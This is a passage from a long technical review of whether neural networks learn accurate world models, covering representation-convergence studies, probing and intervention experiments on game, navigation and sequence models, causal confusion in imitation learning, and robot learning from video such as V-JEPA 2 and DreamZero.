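If serving many goals forces features to be accurate, artificial neural networks trained in different ways should come to represent the world similarly, since they all describe the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

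One of Huh and colleagues' reasons resembles the argument about frogs. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so each added task reduces the number a network can use. Richens and colleagues' theorem that agents with many goals encode the world's dynamics follows a similar logic. Huh and colleagues also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

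The latent states of two networks may have different lengths, and their coordinates may mean different things, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the 10 images whose latent vectors were closest to that of the image in a vision model, and the 10 captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

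score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and Nᵢ is the set of neighbours of pair i. Identical neighbourhoods score 1. With 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, unrelated networks score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with vision models. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between vision and language was 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

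They also give a mathematical argument for convergence, based on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between the latent vectors of observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur near each other. If cups and saucers appear together four times as often as chance would predict, the ratio is 4 in both photographs and captions, so both encoders should learn the same similarity. This requires every event to correspond to exactly one photograph and one caption, and vice versa. Real observations don't meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph may not show the cup behind the kettle, and the caption "a cup on a table" fits countless scenes.

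Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't prove that their features are accurate. Networks may agree because they learned from overlapping parts of the internet or because researchers favour similar designs. Two encoders could agree about every one of Pendharkar's images even if both discarded the coin flip, the one feature that determined the best action.

### Tests of convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities between examples at once. For two unrelated networks, its score grows roughly with the number of latent dimensions divided by the number of examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the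 other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 each allow 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but networks still shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

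Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. With only 1,024 images to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million images, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

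The vision and language models did agree on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest 10 items, the agreement score stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Similarity to vision models also stopped increasing among language models that did better on reasoning tests. This matters for action because a robot reaching for a cup's handle needs to know the cup's pose, and the two kinds of network seem to differ on such fine details.

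Other results are also mixed. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which networks behaved alike but had different internal representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because their measures differ in strength. Two networks can give an item the same neighbours but place them at different distances. An item's ten nearest neighbours are also much closer to it in a collection of millions than in one of 1,024, so the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of scale. Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. In one family of language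 models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle or last layers directly, the trend kept the same direction after the correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The evidence for shared coarse categories is therefore good, while the case for a single detailed model of reality is much weaker.

### The number of goals and the room for features

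Neither line of argument predicts accurate features in an agent with one narrow job. Huh and colleagues say that their argument holds only for systems trained to do well at many tasks, and that a special-purpose system may use shortcuts detached from reality. Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman's theory may fit a dung beetle, whose ball of dung may serve only one goal. This matches the earlier finding that features shaped by a single reward can merge states that a different reward would separate.

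Having many goals may not be enough either if the agent can store many features. Berke and colleagues point out that a perceptual system with more dimensions than tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task. A robot with ten tasks and a latent state of 192 numbers could store ten payoff scores and no accurate measure of how full a cup is. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, expect the representations of larger networks to converge more, partly because larger networks tend to find simple solutions. One measure of fullness may be simpler to learn than ten separate scores. The comparisons of existing networks can't settle this, because larger networks have often also learned from more data.

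The difference would show if the robot received an eleventh task, such as emptying the fullest cup first. A robot that represented fullness would already have the feature it needed, but one with only the ten scores might have to learn a new feature.

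## What has been found inside trained agents

Researchers can test whether a robot represents how full a cup is without giving the robot a new task. They can look for that feature in the network's internal activity, then alter the activity and see whether the robot handles the cup differently. They have tried this mostly on networks that play board games or find routes, because they know the true state at every step. Some of these networks are agents trained by reward, and others are sequence models, which only learn to predict the next item in a sequence.

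### From probe to intervention

To look for fullness, a researcher records the network's activity while the robot handles thousands of cups, labels each recording with how full the cup was, and trains a probe to predict the label from the activity. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It computes a score w·a for each possible label, where a is the vector of activity and w is the vector of weights learned for that label, and picks the label with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on recordings it was not trained on.

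A good result on this test does not by itself show that training helped the network represent the feature. The camera image already shows how full the cup is, and even a network with random weights passes on much of its input. A powerful probe might also compute the fullness itself from activity that is little more than a copy of the image. Researchers therefore run the same kind of probe on an untrained network, or directly on the observation. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the feature easier to read.

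Even then, the network may contain the feature without using it. To test for use, the researcher shifts the activity along w until the probe reads "full" for an empty cup, then watches how the robot carries the cup. As a control, the researcher also makes a shift of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance might change what the robot does.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

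*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this work. It studied Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

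Linear probes read the board poorly. Their error rate per square never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, reduced the error to 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed near 26%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

They then adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones. Predictions made without the adjustment contained 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so the predictions weren't based on memories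 of similar positions from training. They had to edit several successive layers. In one example, the activity in the layer after the first edit represented the original disc again, presumably because the list of moves was still available to the model.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the same network and traced the apparent nonlinearity to the labels. The earlier probes were trained to classify each disc as black or white, but the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let x be +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when x·t = 1. A linear probe can read x but cannot multiply it by t, so it can identify whose disc it is but not its colour. A failed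 probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong feature to look for.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the analysis to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and the different models had learned similar features.

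### A map without sight

Othello-GPT pursues no goal, so it provides little evidence about what agents learn from reward. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses without a camera. At each step, an agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It had no sensor for walls, and its general-purpose recurrent network had no map module. It earned reward for progress towards the goal and for reaching it.

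In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached 95.1% of their goals. Their routes were about 63% as efficient as the shortest ones, compared with 46% for a wall-following program that the researchers told which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or about 89 metres of travel.

A linear probe of the agent's memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy. The agent has to infer collisions, which it can do when an attempt to move forward hardly changes its position.

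Wijmans and colleagues tested for a map by letting one agent reach a goal, then copying its final memory into a second agent with the same start and goal. The second agent did far better than it would have without the memory, and it usually skipped the first agent's detours. It also did better in the opposite direction. A record of the first agent's actions would have reproduced the detours, so the memory must contain something about the layout. A separate decoder could also recover a detailed plan of the free space from the memory, which did not retain excursions that didn't help the agent reach the goal.

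This is good evidence that reward can produce a map without any training objective for making one. But the agent was rewarded at nearly every step, so we can't tell from this result what would happen to a robot rewarded only on delivery. The agent was also given its own position and only had to learn where the walls were. The variety of houses used in training mattered too. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

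### Plans in a model-free agent

Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent's choices reveal a world model, but did not establish whether the agent uses it to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent, called DRC, learned from reward and has no separate world model. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them three times before each move.

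Bush and colleagues probed for two features of each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either feature is labeled "never" if the event won't happen. The board doesn't show these features because they depend on the agent's future moves. Linear probes predicted both from the agent's internal activity at the square far more accurately than probes given the raw board.

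Together, the decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before acting made its plans better predictors of what it later did.

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and one of its direction vectors to the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

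| Layer edited | Walking, probe's vectors | Walking, random vectors | Pushing, probe's vectors | Pushing, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for walking, but the probe's vectors still had a clear advantage. They changed the agent's route over a whole episode, as expected if the agent were following an internal plan.

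The design made such a plan easier to learn and to find, because the agent received a symbolic board instead of camera images and every layer of its network had the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network. They acknowledge that it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

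### Belief states in transformers

The moves in Othello and the board in Sokoban determine the state exactly, but a robot whose cup is hidden behind a kettle has to work with probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a belief state when it is trained only to predict the next symbol.

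One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a coin flip. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the source is, but can work it out gradually. After each symbol x, the reader updates the belief b with

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s)·P(x, s′ | s)

where s and s′ are the source's old and new positions in the cycle, and the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The beliefs and predictions after some short strings are as follows.

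| Symbols seen | Source is about to give 0 / 1 / a coin flip | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbol after that. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next symbol could therefore merge them.

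Shai and colleagues trained transformers on small sources and used linear regression to read the belief state from the networks' activity. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activity. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling the labels made the pattern disappear.

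The more informative source has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal states (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The researchers had to combine activity from all layers to find these beliefs, because the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

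This supports the case for learning by prediction, because training on one-step predictions also gave the network information about the more distant future. However, a regression can't show that the network uses the belief state, and these sources have far fewer hidden states than a real environment such as a kitchen.

### Legal turns and an incoherent map

The most influential negative results come from Keyon Vafa and his collaborators. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue against treating correct next steps as evidence of a world model. For example, players might take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

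Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Some transformers learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with altered distances, and some from random walks.

The main test compares two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. Another test replaced some of the model's turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely, forcing it to find a new route.

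| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position read by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes with 10% forced turns | Valid routes with 75% forced turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so they concluded that random errors alone could not explain the model's mistakes. GPT-4 showed a similar problem with seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it accepted the same continuations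 after different clues that left the same arrangements possible.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since examined the random-walk network's internal activity, and in *World Modeling in Transformers* they reject that diagnosis. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity, at least 90% of the time, that the taxi was there. They then changed the encoded position to another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the false position, compared with 8% when they used features of random intersections and never without an edit. The network also encodes streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and supplied a legal move, the feature for the correct next intersection increased the most in 76.6% of cases.

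Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in how the network tracks its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the closest other direction. Since cos 48° is about 0.67, a signal for one intersection also registers about two-thirds as strongly for the other. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the position signal weakens and the noise grows, so a wrong intersection can register more strongly than the correct one. The training routes almost never contained such situations.

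The same explanation applies to the test of continuations. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network's activity at the end of both routes correctly represented the intersection they shared, although 94 pairs failed the test. The network went wrong later, during the continuation. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced turns rose from 63% to 72%.

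This is a strong reply for one network, and it shows that a map drawn from a model's errors can differ greatly from the map inside it. But the repaired network still failed more than a quarter of the rides with forced turns. The reply also doesn't hold for the models trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the one trained on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues' probe had read 91% of positions in that type of model, but their figure averages over all positions visited and comes from a different kind of probe. If the pattern holds elsewhere, recordings of experts who always take the best route may be poor training data for learning world models.

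The training objective also mattered. Beckmann and colleagues found that, in smaller networks trained on random walks, a probe could recover 82% of streets without latent prediction and 95% with it. A street determines which intersection a move leads to, so latent prediction should favour it.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network learns new tasks rather than how it performs on the task it was trained for. A network that has learned how a system works should need only a few examples to answer new questions about it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

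They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in Earth's solar system. The predictions were poor. After training the network further on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. The same search recovered Newton's law, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

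Othello models failed in a similar way. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the correct one. They infer that such networks group positions by what can legally happen next and rely on rules specific to each task. They cite two 2024 studies of GPT models, one on Othello and one on mathematical tasks, that also described the models' computations as "bags of heuristics".

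Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network but interpret it differently. For 91% of intersections, the internal feature was closest to the average feature for intersections with the same legal moves. The network could still distinguish individual intersections. The grouping made its errors less harmful, because when it confused two intersections, a move that was legal at one was often legal at the other. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a more detailed representation.

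*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike than two distant ones. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from these words with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate position for the planet, a network can't calculate its distance from the sun, which Newton's law requires.

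They trained new transformers on plain numbers, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to correct errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, the activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Basic mechanics explains why. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt the time step, then

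r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a·Δt²

The network has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, when it is given only two positions, but it can fit a curve and extend it when it is given 100.

The network that fitted curves made better long-range predictions, so selecting for accuracy would have favoured it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They also used linear probes without interventions. Probes of each network scored about 0.9 on the quantity it supposedly didn't use, so their case depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.999. Someone who had examined only one network might have taken 0.9 as a success.

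### A world model or a collection of local rules?

A collection of local rules that predicts correctly is a world model in the broad sense. The dispute is about whether the network has one in a narrower sense, a single description of its situation that the rest of the network uses.

A world model and a collection of rules can be hard to tell apart because a network may use rules to compute its world model. An Othello network might contain thousands of rules such as "if this square has just been played and that one belongs to the opponent, flip the disc between them". If the results go into a single record of the board that all later processing uses, the network has a world model built out of rules. If each rule leads straight to a move, the network has no such record, and changing one fact about the board would mean changing many rules. This second case is close to what Brooks had in mind.

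If an agent has a shared record, different histories leading to the same state should produce the same internal state, and a single edit should affect everything that depends on the edited fact, as in the test proposed for the kitchen robot. The taxi network trained on random walks comes closest to meeting both conditions. Two routes to an intersection produced the same encoded position, and after an edit the network combined the false position correctly with its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed a separate feature encoding the direction of the destination, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places. Because the network encodes the map and the direction separately, "a world model" is too simple a description even here. The blind agents provide weaker evidence, because copying a whole memory doesn't isolate any one fact in it.

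Vafa and colleagues would answer that a model is of little use if the network can't apply it to a new task, even if a probe can read it well. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to rely on a network, but it is less reliable for finding out what the network contains, because a network trained further on a few examples may not use a feature it has. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

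Probes and interventions together can show that a network has a particular feature and acts on it. They are much worse at showing that a feature is missing or that a set of features is complete, because the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. In Othello, researchers had to choose whether to probe for colour or ownership on each of the 64 squares, but nobody has a comparable list of features for a kitchen.

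## Whether features learned by watching are enough for acting

Othello-GPT learned to track a board from recorded games, without choosing any of the moves. If a robot could learn about kitchens the same way, its developers could train an encoder on the huge stock of existing video and add action later. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its goal is for machines to learn to understand the world, and to act in it, largely by observation. Others hold that an agent has to act to learn which features matter. O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor account suggests this too, because it treats seeing as a skill that depends on how one's own movements change the image.

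The two sides often have different data in mind. A cooking video contains no motor commands. A recording of a person steering a robot by remote control contains both images and commands, but a robot that later learns from it did not choose the commands. Only a robot that tries its own actions can find out what happens when it does something no demonstrator did.

### What a recording leaves out

A network trained on video learns P(o′ | h), the probability of the next observation given the history. To plan, a robot needs P(o′ | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that the robot sets the action itself instead of finding it in a recording. Video without actions averages over whatever people happened to do:

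P(o′ | h) = Σₐ P(a | h)·P(o′ | h, a)

Suppose a camera films only a countertop, and nine in ten of the cups that slide towards the edge stay on the counter. In one kitchen, the cups stop by themselves because the surface is rough. In another, the surface is smooth, and people out of view tilt the counter back. The recordings could be identical, but a robot deciding whether to intervene needs to know which kitchen it is in.

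Recording the actions doesn't always solve the problem. P(o′ | h, a) matches P(o′ | h, do(a)) only if nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the choice of action and its result. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, has a similar problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving network whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

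Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for five pedestrians, for 20 frames each time. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes out one frame after the driver stops braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames per pedestrian, or 10 in total, so it matches the driver's behaviour 99% of the time. A rule based on pedestrians might match only 97% of the time, because some pedestrians are hard to make out. Training would therefore favour the rule based on the light. On the road, however, the light is off at first and comes on only after braking, so the network never brakes, even for pedestrians.

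In this recording the light is on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 95 of them:

P(brake | light on) = 0.95

If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake only for pedestrians, which is 10% of the time:

P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10

Another thousand hours of the same driving would leave the first figure at 0.95. Finding the second figure requires interfering with the light or letting the network drive.

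de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in five control tasks. In Pong, the network that received this extra information predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than one that didn't, but it scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which networks copied a driver with or without a record of the car's recent path.

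| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied widely, and the original experimenters did not attribute the result to causal confusion. The result still complicates the argument that an agent should use its history. A history also shows what the driver was just doing, and a network that learns only from recordings can copy those actions instead of responding to the road.

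An imitator that relies on the wrong features can correct the mistake with a little acting. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could choose actions from any subset of its input features. They ran it with different subsets and used the rewards to work out which features to keep. This took tens of trial episodes in two simple control tasks. For Atari games, they took the features from an encoder trained by reconstruction. An agent can therefore learn its features by watching, then act to find out which ones to use.

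Choosing which recorded features a policy should use works best if each number in the representation stands for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the inputs of one task, so that every number mixed several facts, the reward fell from −137 to −145. The true cause must also be in the recording. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. If the camera did not record a hazard that the driver saw, no choice among the recorded features will correct the policy.

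### Held and Hein's kittens

*Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963), by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, reports the classic experiment on whether perception requires action. They raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked in a harness. Its movements turned the carousel and carried the other kitten around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same patterns move past.

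Later, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws as a surface approached and avoided a drop covered with glass, while the kittens that had ridden did neither. Held and Hein concluded that an animal develops visually guided behaviour only if its own movement changes what it sees.

Besides missing out on walking, the passive kittens saw the scene move regardless of how they moved their legs inside the gondola. They may have learned that their movements had no effect on what they saw, or stopped paying attention. Walk, Shepherd and Miller tested the second possibility in *Attention and the depth perception of kittens* (1988) and found that kittens could learn to avoid the drop without walking about if they had toy cars to watch. The original tests also measured what the kittens did, so a kitten might have seen the drop without using what it saw to guide its paws.

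The passive kittens passed the tests after about two days of moving freely in a lit room. Watching may have already given them useful features that they only had to connect to movement, or they may have learned everything in those two days. The result fits both explanations equally well.

### Pretrained visual features for robots

In a similar comparison in the early 2020s, robotics researchers trained an encoder on photographs or videos of people, froze it, and trained only the policy on robot data. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues reported in *R3M* (2022) that features from videos of human activity raised success in simulated manipulation by more than 20% over training from scratch. With these features, a robot arm in a real apartment could learn tasks from 20 demonstrations.

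Hansen, Yuan and colleagues then compared frozen encoders with a stronger baseline in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022). Randomly altering the training images made a small network trained from scratch surprisingly competitive with the frozen encoders. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex for Embodied Intelligence?* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders on 17 tasks and found that none was best at all of them, and that adapting an encoder to the task substantially improved performance. Features learned by watching could therefore reduce the amount of robot data needed, but keeping them frozen limited performance.

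These encoders describe the present scene but don't predict how an action would change it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't count a static encoder as a world model. It counts a video-prediction network only if the network becomes part of a system for judging what a robot's actions will do.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

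V-JEPA 2 first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent states of hidden patches. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions", so they added a second stage of training in which the system learns to predict the effects of actions.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. Each action was the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening from one frame to the next. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or success labels.

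Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The system received goal images and planned towards them in latent space, as LeWorldModel does. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot recordings and then fine-tuned to copy actions from the full dataset that the 62 hours came from. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

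| Task | V-JEPA 2 with the action predictor | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a robot can learn simple manipulation without trying any actions of its own. The causal problem is probably mild in these tasks, because the arm goes where the command sends it, whatever the operator's reasons. Grasping is more susceptible because operators tend to close the gripper when they can see that the grip is good. The recordings therefore include fewer examples of what happens when it closes at the wrong moment.

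The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because the two systems differ in almost every other way. A better test would train the same predictor on an encoder that had learned only from the 62 hours of robot data. A large amount of video is clearly not enough on its own. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, to the same robot data. In one laboratory it reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates.

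People also helped V-JEPA 2 with pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate goal images as well as the final one, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The camera's position mattered because the predictor had to infer from the image which way the arm would move, so the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Freezing the encoder also risks leaving out information needed for action. Pendharkar found that latent prediction can discard an unpredictable signal that determines the best action. If V-JEPA 2's encoder had discarded the colour of a signal lamp, training on the robot recordings could not have restored it, because that training updated only the predictor. None of the tasks in the table depends on such a signal. However, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites a probing study in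 which predicting video produced features more relevant to action than reconstructing video did.

### Predicting the video and the action together

Another way to use passive video is to predict what a successful robot would see and then work out how to bring it about. Zhu describes policies and world models as parts of one joint distribution over actions and observations, which one can split in two ways:

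P(a, o′ | h) = P(a | h)·P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h)·P(a | h, o′)

An agent can choose an action and predict its result, or it can predict the next observation and then use inverse dynamics to find the action that leads to it. With the second approach, video without actions can train the prediction, P(o′ | h), so robot data are needed mainly to train the inverse dynamics, P(a | h, o′). If the predicted video shows the gripper closing around a cup, the robot only has to work out the commands for that movement.

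Earlier systems did this in two stages, according to *Action Images* (2026), while newer ones, such as NVIDIA's DreamZero, generate the video and the actions together. To build DreamZero, Ye, Ge and colleagues (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter video generator on about 500 hours of recordings of a remote-controlled, two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes and shops. They compared it with policies built on models pretrained on still images and text, using average task progress as the score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

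| Model | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best comparison policy already trained on thousands of hours of robot data | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Comparison policies with no earlier robot data | near 0% | under 1% |

All the tests used unfamiliar surroundings and objects. The bottom row is the fairest comparison, because those policies trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero and also started without robot experience. It suggests that video prepares a policy for movement much better than captioned photographs do. Still, on a second robot, DreamZero completed only 22.5% of new tasks, though it averaged 49% progress on them.

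Ye and colleagues also tested whether more watching alone would help. For nine of the tasks missing from the robot data, they added 12 minutes of video of people doing them, with no action data. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead, it rose to 55.4%. These gains are promising but could be partly luck. The averages have standard errors between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so if the trials were independent, each gain is less than one and a half times its own standard error.

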